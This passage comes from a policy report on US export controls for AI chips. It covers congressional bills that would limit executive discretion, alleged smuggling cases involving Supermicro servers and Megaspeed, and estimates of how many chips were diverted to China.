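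Supporters also object to what the executive gets in return for loosening controls. Lawfare, a national security law publication, describes the administration's theory that America does better by selling chips to China than by leaving the market to Chinese chipmakers. The sales bring revenue to Nvidia and AMD, and the US Treasury collects a 25 percent tariff. The administration also suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of a trade deal. If that rule had been in a statute, the President would have needed Congress's agreement to suspend it.

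FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports tighter controls, compares AI chips to weapons. Since 1976, the executive has had to notify Congress of major arms sales and give it a chance to block them, but the executive can approve a large sale of AI chips without notifying Congress.

### Speed and bargaining room

The usual argument for leaving the policy to the executive is that Congress is too slow. A House committee chairman introduced the main bill on chip sales to China in December 2025, and it was still not law a year later. In that time, BIS eased sales to China, moved the UAE into a more favorable country group and imposed the November 2026 rule. Newer chips could also make a performance threshold written into law obsolete.

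This argument is weaker than it seems because speed matters most for tightening controls, and the bills mainly limit how far the executive can relax controls on China. BIS could still make stricter rules take effect on the day it published them. The executive has also been slow when it had all the power it needed, as with the license requirement for Malaysia and Thailand.

The argument about bargaining is better, because an official who cannot relax a control has nothing to offer in exchange for a promise like the one G42 made to end its cooperation with China. But the main bill restricts sales to companies from China and a few other adversaries, so the executive could still bargain with the UAE or Malaysia over sales to their own companies, and would lose bargaining power mostly with Beijing.

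Much of the disagreement about whether Congress or the President should control chip exports stems from disagreement about which exports to allow. People who think H200 sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology have little reason to want a statute restricting those sales. People who think the sales are dangerous would probably worry less about executive discretion if the current President shared their view.

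### How the AI OVERWATCH Act would work

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) on December 18, 2025. The administration was then moving to approve H200 sales to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). Mast's committee passed the bill 42 to 2 on January 21, 2026. Senators introduced their own version on April 30, with two Republican and three Democratic cosponsors, according to the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, *AI OVERWATCH Act of 2026* (2026).

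In June 2026, Mast offered a revised version as an amendment to the defense bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It covers companies located or headquartered in China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Russia, and companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The Secretary of State could add other arms-embargoed countries. For these buyers, the amendment would work as follows:

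1. All existing licenses for AI chips would end when the law took effect.
2. Commerce would have to refuse every new application within one business day. This freeze would end 14 days after Commerce sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy".
3. After the freeze, Commerce would still have to refuse every application for the most powerful chips, which the amendment calls "restricted".
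4. Before approving a license for less powerful AI chips, Commerce would have to send the application, the proposed license and several certifications to one committee in each chamber. It would then have to wait 30 days, during which Congress could block the sale by enacting a joint resolution.

The amendment sets no deadline for the strategy, so the administration would largely control how long the freeze lasted. Officials who wanted to resume sales could write the strategy in a few weeks.

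A chip would be restricted if its TPP were 21,000 or more, or if its performance density were 21 or more and its TPP at least 1,600. The H100 and H200 have a TPP of 15,832 on a chip of about 814 square millimeters, so:

15,832 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4

Both would fall slightly below the two limits, while Nvidia's B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, would be far above them. The limits would therefore roughly match the threshold that BIS set in January 2026, when it agreed to consider sales to China of chips up to the level of the H200.

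For any chip first marketed after January 1, 2026, the TPP limit would be only 4,800. Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips for China that fell just below a US threshold. Under this provision, it could still apply to sell the H200 to China, but it could not sell a new chip with a TPP of 20,000 there.

### A veto and four certifications

Congressional review is probably weaker than it sounds. In 1983, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot block an executive decision by its own vote alone and must pass a measure and present it to the President. A President who wanted to approve a chip sale could veto the resolution against it, and Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override the veto.

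In 2019, Congress passed three resolutions to block arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. President Trump vetoed them, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

The 30-day window makes blocking a sale even harder. The President has ten days, excluding Sundays, to act on a measure, or up to twelve calendar days. Congress would therefore have to pass a resolution by about the eighteenth day to be sure of the President's decision before the window closed, and earlier to leave time to override a veto. The window grows to 60 days for sales that Commerce submits between July 10 and September 7, when members are often away.

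Mast's original bill gave these resolutions a fast track, using the Senate's procedure for arms sales and a privileged status in the House. The June amendment leaves both out. Without them, leaders who did not want to embarrass a President of their own party could decline to schedule a vote.

Even a nearly unanimous committee vote for the bill does not show that Congress would stop a sale. A Republican who supports congressional review may still hesitate to vote against a deal that a Republican President has announced.

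The certifications might restrict the executive more. Commerce would have to certify four things about each sale:

- The license includes verifiable and enforceable ways to keep the buyer from supporting the military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities of a country of concern.
- The sale will not harm the US defense industrial base, including the supply of chips to American customers.
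- The sale will not harm American technology leadership or the US lead over the buyer's country in total installed computing power.
- The sale will not harm national security.

Read literally, the certification about computing power would rule out almost any sale to China, because each imported chip adds to China's total. Officials would presumably read it more loosely and say that a few thousand chips make no meaningful difference. The test is also odd for intermediary countries, because the certification would be easier to make if a Chinese company put the same chips in Malaysia, where they would not count as installed in China.

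Nobody outside the government could easily challenge a doubtful certification, because the amendment would put the new requirements in the part of the 2018 Act that Congress exempted from ordinary court review. But the committees would see the application and Commerce's analysis in advance, which they now have to request. A resolution could also make the buyer's name and the number of chips public.

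### What it would change in intermediary countries

The OVERWATCH Act would write a version of the headquarters rule into law, because it applies to reexports and in-country transfers as well as direct exports. Under the June amendment, Commerce would have to deny a license to send B200s to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur, while a license for H200s would go through congressional review. BIS already presumptively refuses to license both, so the immediate effect would be small. But a future administration could not drop the policy by amending a regulation.

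A Malaysian-owned data center company could buy either chip without notice to Congress. So could G42, even though its purchases are much larger than those of most Chinese subsidiaries. The amendment would not have stopped the Diffusion Rule, its rescission or the naming of five countries in November, so the reversals that have mattered most to host governments would remain possible.

The amendment would loosen controls on American cloud companies. A "trusted United States person" would need no license under the main chip provisions, §§ 742.6 and 744.23, to send AI chips to its own data centers outside Macau, Hong Kong and the D:5 countries. To qualify, a company would have to:

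- meet security standards, including standards for remote access
- check its customers and undergo yearly audits or attestations
- keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States
- limit owners from countries of concern to a combined 10 percent.

The statutory exemption would be harder to get than BIS's November exclusion for American companies, but it would extend beyond the five named countries to others with older license requirements, such as Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. It would also reduce the executive's bargaining power, because officials could no longer delay a trusted company's data center while negotiating with the host government.

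The amendment does not exempt trusted companies from § 744.24, the November control on computing power for Chinese companies. It would only require BIS to "consider options" for extending the exemption to companies from allied countries, so a Japanese cloud company would get no immediate relief.

### Tracking chips, renting chips and serving Americans first

The U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would affect intermediary countries more directly, since it applies to AI chips going to any foreign country. It would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require security mechanisms that verify a chip's location, and chips would need them before any export, reexport or in-country transfer. The bill has bipartisan support, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0, according to Legis1, a website that covers Congress.

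The wording could complicate secondhand sales. A Malaysian company that resells H100s to another Malaysian company makes an in-country transfer, so the chips would need the mechanism even if Nvidia had sold them years earlier. The seller could probably comply if Commerce accepted a software update, but might be unable to resell the chips legally if Commerce required new hardware.

The Chip Security Act would require chips to have location checks but leave Commerce to decide how good the checks are, because it asks only for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate". A July 2025 redraft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), gave Commerce more discretion. It extended the deadline to one year and said that mechanisms must "secure" the chip, where the original had said the chip must be "outfitted" with them. The new wording seems to allow a check that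 is not built into the chip.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would give the executive more power without directing how that power is used. Explicit authority over rentals would give the November rule a firmer legal basis and could let BIS cover data centers in the United States. But a President who did not want to restrict rentals could leave the new authority unused.

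The GAIN AI Act of 2025 would have required chipmakers to give American customers priority before selling advanced chips to China and other adversaries. It would have had little effect on buyers in intermediary countries such as Malaysia. The Senate included it in its version of the fiscal 2026 defense bill in October 2025, but congressional negotiators left it out of the final text that December.

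| Bill | Effect on the executive | Effect on intermediary countries | Status on December 9, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Must refuse some sales and submit others to Congress | Covers Chinese-owned buyers there and exempts trusted American companies | Passed House committee 42–2; reportedly in the defense bill |
| Chip Security Act | Must require location checks but chooses the technique | Covers AI chips sent to or resold in every foreign country | Passed House committee 42–0; reportedly in the defense bill |
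| Remote Access Security Act | May control rentals | Could cover data centers in any country | Passed the House in January 2026 |
| GAIN AI Act | Would have had to put American customers first | Little direct effect | Left out of the fiscal 2026 defense bill |

### The fiscal 2027 defense bill

Congress passes a defense authorization bill every year, so members often attach measures to it that would struggle to pass alone. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on December 8. It combines the bill the committee reported on June 16 with the one the House passed on July 22.

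Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report for Reuters in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the bill's chip provisions would give Congress power over advanced chip exports and make businesses track their chips. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Business Times, identifies these provisions as the OVERWATCH and Chip Security Acts. Both reports say the bill also contains the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. The MATCH Act has little to do with finished chips routed through third countries.

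The negotiators seem to have changed the OVERWATCH Act since June. Chris McGuire, a National Security Council official under President Biden, told Reuters that the bill would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Mast's June amendment had no time limit for its ban on restricted chips. An 18-month ban would bind the current administration for most of its remaining time in office and leave the next one freer to choose.

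McGuire also said that the bill would force Commerce to require licenses for remote access to AI chips. This would go further than the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control rentals but not force it to. BIS could argue that its November rule already meets the requirement, but Congress would have to accept that a control on chips bound for data centers, with a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, counts as a control on remote access.

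The bill was due before the House Rules Committee on December 9, with final votes in both chambers to follow, according to *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), from the Swedish technology site Techkoll. The Business Times expected Congress to pass the new export controls within days.

The bill could still face disputes unrelated to chips. The House passed its earlier version by only 216 to 212, because most Democrats opposed the war in Iran. Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version a week before for the same reason, according to Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. President Trump had also said he would sign no other legislation until Congress sent him a voter identification bill.

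A veto would be politically damaging but not unprecedented. Trump vetoed the defense bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him. This time Congress would have very little room for delay, because any bill it has not finished by early January 2027 expires with the old Congress.

### Whether pressure works without a law

Members of Congress can try to influence chip policy without passing anything. They write letters, hold hearings and threaten legislation. Three episodes give some idea of how the executive responds:

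| Episode | Pressure from Congress | What the executive did |
|---|---|---|
| Draft rule on Malaysia and Thailand, 2025 | Leaders of the House China committee urged licenses for countries like Singapore | Drafted a rule but did not issue it |
| Fiscal 2026 defense bill | The Senate included the GAIN AI Act | Backed the effort to remove it, then eased some sales to China |
| November 2026 rule | Members demanded answers about Megaspeed, and several bills were pending | Issued the rule |

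In the first episode, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi's letter of January 2025 may have helped prompt the draft rule, but officials already had reports of smuggling through Southeast Asia. The letter did not lead the administration to issue the rule that year. The administration negotiated trade deals with Malaysia and China that autumn, which gave it reasons to wait, though no official has publicly explained the delay.

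The second episode, the GAIN AI Act, is the clearest case of Congress backing down. Nvidia led the lobbying against the act with the White House's support, according to The Business Times. In January 2026, a month after negotiators dropped the provision, BIS eased restrictions on some chip sales to China. The administration had already announced its plan to allow H200 sales, so it would probably have eased the restrictions anyway.

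The January rule addressed one of the bill's concerns by limiting a product's shipments to China relative to its US shipments. That limit may have been a concession to senators who wanted Americans served first. Commerce may equally have chosen it on its own, since a chip shortage at home would have embarrassed the administration.

The November rule is the best evidence that pressure works, though its timing can mislead. BIS released it 13 days after midterm elections in which Democrats won both chambers of Congress, but Commerce had been working on such controls since at least 2025. The elections, like the Megaspeed scandal, could have affected the rule's timing without much affecting its content.

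The elections could even have delayed the rule, since an administration worried about technology shares might have preferred to wait until after the vote. On that reading, the rule came out in November because it had become less politically risky, not because Congress had become more threatening.

The Information reported that the rule could help Commerce push back on criticism, which is some direct evidence of a political motive. The rule's contents also fit the criticism over Megaspeed better than they fit the bills then before Congress. The rule dealt with third countries and rented computing power, while the OVERWATCH Act is mainly about sales to Chinese companies. If the administration had wanted to head off that bill, it could have reversed its January decision on the H200.

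The Megaspeed controversy also makes it hard to isolate Congress's influence, because it prompted both branches to act at once. The Business Times reports that the bills had been in the works for months before fresh criticism of Nvidia pushed lawmakers to back them. BIS may have been responding to the same press coverage rather than to Congress. BIS could also have influenced Congress, since a rule that exposed gaps in the bureau's authority gave members another reason to legislate.

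### Hearings and money

Letters are the easiest form of pressure and seem to be the weakest. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi's request concerning Singapore took 22 months to become policy, and BIS might have issued the rule anyway. Lawmakers demanded information about Megaspeed only after press coverage.

The early December 2026 hearing with Jensen Huang, whom Nvidia had by then rehired as chief executive, had a more visible effect, but on Congress. Before he led the hearing, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved the three bills for inclusion in the defense bill. This removed an important obstacle because his committee has authority over export controls. The tough questioning then increased support for the package in both parties. Shepardson and Freifeld report that Huang denied sharing sensitive information and that the House Intelligence Committee also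 planned to question him in private.

To learn why Commerce approved or delayed a particular sale, members of Congress would need to question the officials who made the decision and obtain the license records, which the committees already have the power to request. Members cannot easily learn this from a hearing with a company's chief executive.

Congress has firmer control over money. It funds BIS through the annual appropriation for the Commerce Department, which is separate from the defense bill. It could bar BIS from spending money to approve certain licenses, or fund more staff to review them. A spending restriction is hard to veto because the President would have to reject the whole funding bill. But such restrictions usually last only a year, so they would not give companies the stable rules that supporters of a statute want.

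Cutting BIS's budget to punish it would probably backfire, because honest buyers in Malaysia would wait even longer for their licenses. If the defense bill passed, BIS would also have to prepare certifications, choose and enforce a method of location checking, and perhaps approve trusted American companies within months. It may miss those deadlines unless Congress also pays for enough staff.

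## How many chips are diverted and by what routes

The case for tighter controls on intermediary countries is much stronger if smugglers supply a large share of China's AI computing power than if they move a few thousand chips a year. The best estimates suggest the share is large, but they cover a wide range, and most of the evidence behind them consists of accusations that no court has tested.

People also tend to count three different things together:

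- **Smuggling** means moving a chip into China without the license that US law requires.
- **Buying abroad** means that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary buys chips and runs them outside China. In most countries this needed no license until the headquarters rule took effect in November 2023.
- **Remote access** means that a Chinese company rents computing power from someone else's data center. This was generally lawful before November 2026, and smaller rentals still need no end-use license.

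A Malaysian data center that serves only Chinese companies may involve no smuggling, but the sale of its chips may still have been illegal if the operator hid a Chinese parent company from its supplier. It is unclear whether sales of the most powerful chips to Chinese-owned companies between May 2025 and May 2026 were legal, because of the confusion over the headquarters rule.

### The Supermicro case

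By mid-November 2026, prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to the Department of Justice. One case accounts for most of the alleged value.

In March 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice charged three men with conspiring to divert servers made by the Californian company Supermicro. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who ran its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Fortune (2026) reports that the servers contained H200 and B200 chips and allegedly reached Chinese buyers through an unnamed company in Southeast Asia.

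Prosecutors say this company posed as the real customer, and that brokers working with the defendants then sent most of the servers on to China. When inspectors came to check the equipment, the defendants allegedly showed them dummy servers. According to the indictment, the company could not have stored or used all the servers it was buying. If so, a reviewer who had asked to see its data center before the first delivery might have stopped the scheme, which is an argument for requiring licenses in advance.

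The $2.5 billion that news reports often give as the size of the case is the value of the servers sold to the Southeast Asian company. According to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the American research group Epoch AI, the original indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth of servers to China, all in April and May 2025. The indictment also claims, less specifically, that most of the servers the company ordered went to China.

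On December 8, 2026, prosecutors unsealed a new version of the indictment that adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese electronics executive. Prosecutors say the defendants acted partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). Shao allegedly paid for servers for Megaspeed and used his own companies to hide the real buyers (Scribner, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*, 2026). According to prosecutors, one of those companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems (The Korea Times, *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*, 2026).

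The new indictment quotes a July 2025 text message in which Liaw urged Shao to order 256 servers quickly. At eight chips per server, that would be 2,048 chips, more than a quarter as many as in a 10-megawatt data center of H100s.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026), an Associated Press report. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and Chang and Shao are fugitives. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, which says it is cooperating and that the alleged conduct violated its policies. Prosecutors say the defendants misled the company about where the servers were going, although Liaw also allegedly pressed its compliance staff to hurry their reviews.

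Sun's plea is strong evidence that at least part of the alleged scheme was real, but it does not establish how many servers reached China or whether Liaw is guilty.

### Smaller prosecutions, and the one in Singapore

The other American cases involve far fewer chips. U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced charges in Florida against two Americans and two Chinese nationals living in the United States. U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an alleged attempt to buy chips from a Californian hardware company and send them to China through Thailand. The chip counts in this table are Epoch AI's:

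| Case | Charges announced | Alleged quantity | Alleged route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three men in Singapore | February 2025 | Servers worth about $390 million | Singapore and Malaysia |
| ALX Solutions, California | August 2025 | About 1,600 H100s | Singapore and Malaysia |
| Four people, Florida | November 2025 | About 400 A100s | Malaysia and Thailand |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | March 2026 | Chips worth millions of dollars | Thailand |
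| Supermicro servers | March and December 2026 | Servers worth $2.5 billion, or about 80,000 chips | An unnamed company in Southeast Asia |

The case against Hao Global, a Texas company, is the best established because it ended in a plea deal. The deal covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China.

The Singapore case is different because the charge is fraud. Prosecutors say the three men lied to server suppliers about who would use the equipment, which then went to Malaysia. They can win without proving where the servers went after Malaysia, so even a conviction would not show that any chips reached China. Epoch still includes the case in its count of diverted chips, as two entries of about 5,600 and 10,000 H100s. In both entries, the value of the servers divided by the number of chips is exactly $25,000, so Epoch seems to have inferred the number of chips from the value of the servers.

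Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand each appear in at least two of these cases, which gives some support to BIS's decision to put them on its list of five countries. Brazil appears in none of the cases. But court cases are a poor guide to how common diversion is in each country, because they include only schemes that investigators found. Investigators may also have looked hardest in countries they already suspected.

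### What officials suspect of Megaspeed

Gulf News reports that the December indictment accuses Megaspeed of presenting itself as a lawful cloud provider while helping to divert Nvidia technology. This is the administration's clearest public accusation against the company so far, but the indictment does not charge it. The indictment also does not name or accuse Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, although it refers several times to an "Owner-1" who seems to match her description.

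US officials also suspect that Alice Huang is a Chinese intelligence asset, which China denies. Even if she were, that would be weak evidence of where Megaspeed's chips are.

The more useful evidence is a gap in the company's inventory. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, for at least $4.6 billion. When Nvidia checked the company's sites, it counted servers equivalent to about 86,000 chips:

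136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 chips unaccounted for

The missing chips could be in China, in a warehouse that Nvidia had not visited, or on their way to a data center. The gap does not include the chips that Megaspeed rents to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia. ABC News describes such rentals as part of the company's business, and they need not involve smuggling.

Some of the gap may come from timing. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a later Bloomberg report that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025, according to Malaysian trade records. If the total of 136,000 includes those chips, about a third of the missing chips may have arrived too late for Nvidia to count.

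That shipment seems to conflict with Nvidia's statement that it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025. Nvidia says Commerce has since allowed it to send parts and replacements, but $787 million seems too much for those alone. A server maker or reseller with its own stock may have supplied the chips. In November 2025, Nvidia also told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and was told it did not. That account seems inconsistent with a complete ban imposed five months earlier.

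Nvidia's inspections are also in question. Nvidia told the US government that it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment. In December 2025, it said it had checked more warehouses holding the missing equipment, but did not say how many chips it found there. Bloomberg also found that when Nvidia told US officials how many chips Megaspeed had bought through hardware partners, its count was 50,000 too low. This may be the same shortfall or another one.

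Nvidia says it "thoroughly investigated and debunked" the diversion claims in 2025, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Jensen Huang was more cautious before Congress in early December 2026, saying Nvidia had found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted chips but promising to "get to the bottom" of the matter. The attorney general has said there is no evidence that Huang himself broke the law.

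Megaspeed denies the allegations against it. It said in December 2025 that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected its sites several times over six months and confirmed there was no evidence of violations. BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List in November 2026, so it evidently does not think those visits cleared the company. After prosecutors unsealed the new indictment, Megaspeed denied any connection to the server case, according to Kommersant's *Megaspeed ответила на обвинения США по делу о поставках серверов Nvidia* (2026).

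### Counting sellers

Investigators presumably miss a lot of smuggling, so researchers have tried to estimate the total. In October 2023, the think tank CNAS (2023) predicted that Chinese buyers would be able to smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year if they tried. Its estimate for 2024, published in June 2025, was much higher, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips and a median of about 140,000 (CNAS, *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National*, 2025).

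The core of the method is to multiply the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Journalists had already counted sellers. In the summer of 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors online, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips. As Epoch describes the model, CNAS assumed that there were 38 to 150 sellers and that each moved between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The middle values, on a scale that treats doubling and halving alike, are about 75 sellers and 1,565 chips:

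75 × 1,565 ≈ 117,000 chips

This is close to the CNAS median. The number of sellers is fairly well supported, but the top of the range for sales per seller is almost 60 times the bottom. The sales evidence is largely what sellers told reporters. One said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. The estimate would be too high if sellers exaggerated, or if the same chips often passed through two brokers and each counted them as a sale. It would be too low if large Chinese companies mostly arranged their own smuggling, because those chips would never appear on the market.

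### Working from known cases

Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate weights each chip by its peak 8-bit speed relative to an H100, so one B200 counts as roughly 2.3 H100s.

Epoch estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways, first from chips leaving the legitimate supply chain and then from chips reaching buyers in China. Every smuggled chip must go through both steps, so the two estimates should be about the same.

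For the first method, Epoch listed the public allegations of diversion in 2024 and 2025, which totaled about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this figure to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators and journalists had found about 25 percent of the total. The median estimate was about 530,000.

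The estimated total depends most on the detection rate. Epoch's range for that rate is 10 to 80 percent, and the total is eight times as large at 10 percent as at 80. Epoch based its 25 percent figure partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Those comparisons are reasonable because in all three cases, catching one offender can expose years of earlier transactions. But there is no direct evidence that chip smuggling is about as easy to detect as tax evasion.

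The list of allegations also depends heavily on the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, which Epoch counts as about 141,000 and 111,000 H100-equivalents:

(141,000 + 111,000) ÷ 282,000 ≈ 89 percent

Epoch allowed for the possibility that much of this never reached China. It assumed that $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion of the Supermicro servers reached China, and it included scenarios in which Megaspeed diverted nothing. A credible explanation for Megaspeed's missing chips would still lower the estimate considerably.

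In April, Epoch treated Megaspeed and the pass-through company in the Supermicro case as separate because they appeared to have different suppliers. In the December indictment, prosecutors say that some Supermicro servers were for Megaspeed and its customers. If the chips in those servers are also among Megaspeed's missing chips, Epoch counted them twice. Otherwise, Megaspeed may have been involved in diverting more chips than the inventory gap suggests.

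The concentration in two cases also matters for policy, because if most diverted chips pass through a few very large buyers, the government could stop much of the trade by examining large orders. Supporters of country licensing and supporters of wide sales both accept that measure. But big schemes are easier to find than small ones, and hundreds of resellers with a few servers each might move just as many chips without appearing in an indictment. A country-wide license requirement would do more to stop these resellers than examining large orders would.

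Epoch's second method extends CNAS's count of sellers to 2025. Epoch assumes that brokers handle about 82 percent of smuggled chips and raises the total to cover the rest, which gives a median of about 700,000. A *Financial Times* investigation, summarized in Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*, offers a partial check. It used contracts, company documents and interviews to find that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips entered China in the three months after the United States tightened controls in April 2025. Epoch converts this to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, 176,000 would enter in a year, a little over a third of Epoch's figure for 2025. The *Financial Times* presumably missed some sales, but smuggling may also have been unusually heavy in those months because China had just lost access to Nvidia's H20.

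| Estimate | Period | Central estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The middle row is an estimate by Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. The three estimates share much of their evidence, so they don't independently confirm each other. Zakaria projected the CNAS figure for 2024 forward, and Epoch reused CNAS's assumptions about sellers. If CNAS was wrong about how much a typical seller moves, the other two are probably wrong in the same direction, although Epoch's list of known cases limits the error.

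Epoch estimates that the total computing power of smuggled chips tripled from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. Most of that increase came from smugglers switching to Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips. The number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds, from 169,000 to 280,000.

None of these figures covers 2026. Prosecutors have since disrupted several large operations, and BIS has eased restrictions on some direct sales to China, which should reduce demand for smuggled chips if the legal chips are delivered.

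### The share of China's computing power

Epoch says that the publicly alleged diversions, at nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, equal about a quarter of what China imported legally or made itself. That puts the legal and domestic supply at about 1.2 million:

300,000 ÷ 0.25 = 1,200,000

Adding the central estimate of smuggled chips gives China's total, and the smuggled share follows:

660,000 ÷ (1,200,000 + 660,000) ≈ 35 percent

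The share is about 19 percent with Epoch's low estimate of 290,000 and about 57 percent with its high estimate of 1.6 million, so smuggling is substantial even at the low end. Epoch estimates that all the H20 chips China legally imported before the April 2025 restriction had the computing power of around 220,000 H100s, a third of its central estimate for smuggled computing power.

The calculation treats the legal and domestic supply as known, but this supply is also an estimate. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses computing power without more information about customers. If Chinese chipmakers produced more than Epoch estimates, the smuggled share would be smaller.

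The total also leaves out chips outside China. Chinese companies use more than 1.86 million H100-equivalents of computing power when counting what their subsidiaries own abroad and what they rent. Smuggled chips could therefore be a third of the computing power in China but a noticeably smaller share of what Chinese companies can use. Policies that deal only with smuggling would leave this foreign capacity in place.

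### What trade records show

A server that leaves Malaysia for China should appear in both countries' customs statistics. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page reported that for 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

The $3.2 billion difference is what one would expect if smugglers were hiding shipments from Malaysian customs. They would have less reason to hide them on arrival in China, where selling these chips is not illegal. If the whole difference were smuggled AI servers, it would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the average price in Epoch's Supermicro entry, about $17,700 each. That is a little over a quarter of Epoch's central estimate, and the customs data do not depend on indictments or on what sellers tell reporters.

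But the mismatch could have innocent causes. Customs agencies usually record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they are going. If a Malaysian factory sells an ordinary server to a distributor in Singapore, who resells it in Shanghai, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Singapore. The statistics then show a gap even though nobody has broken the law. The category also covers servers without restricted chips, and some of the trade may have been in products that China could legally buy.

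Epoch goes little further than calling the data "consistent with" smuggling. Comparing the gap between Malaysia's and China's figures for their server trade with the gap for similar goods that nobody needs to smuggle would help. If their figures for ordinary computer parts also differ by a factor of six, the server gap is little evidence of smuggling.

Customs records show where chips arrive better than Nvidia's revenue by country does, because they are based on deliveries rather than billing. Epoch AI runs an online tool that uses these records to estimate each country's share of AI chip imports. But import records can't show who used a chip after it arrived, and remote access leaves no customs record because nothing is shipped across a border.

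Records of individual shipments are more informative than national totals. Megaspeed's GB300 imports became known because Malaysian records tied them to a particular company and month. To show diversion, an investigator would still have to match such a record with an inspection or a second shipment out of the country.

### Nvidia's view

Nvidia has long maintained that diversion is rare. In May 2025, Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion, and pointed out that Nvidia's newest systems weigh nearly two tons. The company has also argued that building data centers from smuggled chips makes little technical or economic sense, because Nvidia services and supports only authorized products.

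The argument about weight, like David Sacks's about two-ton racks, does not apply to eight-chip servers. The argument about support is better, because smuggled chips probably break down more often for lack of maintenance, and some may sit idle. As a result, 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are likely to provide less computing power than the same number bought legally. But Chinese buyers were paying well above the normal price for these chips in 2025, which suggests they expected to get good use out of them.

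Nvidia knows more than anyone else about how many chips it has made and which manufacturers bought them, but less about what happens after a manufacturer builds them into a server and sells it through a distributor. It also has an interest in finding little diversion, since finding widespread smuggling would strengthen the case for controls that reduce its sales.

Huang's May 2025 statement is hard to defend now that Hao Global and Sun have pleaded guilty. Nvidia could more plausibly say that diversion is small relative to its business. Epoch's central estimate is only about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, and a company could lose track of that much without seeing anything strange in its sales figures. The same chips make up about a third of China's computing power, because China has so much less than the United States.

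## Whether the controls can be enforced

The Bureau of Industry and Security had 299 enforcement positions in fiscal 2026 to police all controlled goods worldwide, from aircraft parts to AI chips. How well a license requirement can prevent diversion depends largely on what the enforcement staff can check.

Suppose a Taiwanese manufacturer wants to send 1,000 H100s, in 125 servers, to a new data center company in Malaysia. Such a shipment has required a license since November 2026. The manufacturer has to check the buyer, the agencies have to review the application, and someone has to find out later whether the servers are still there.

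### What the seller can find out

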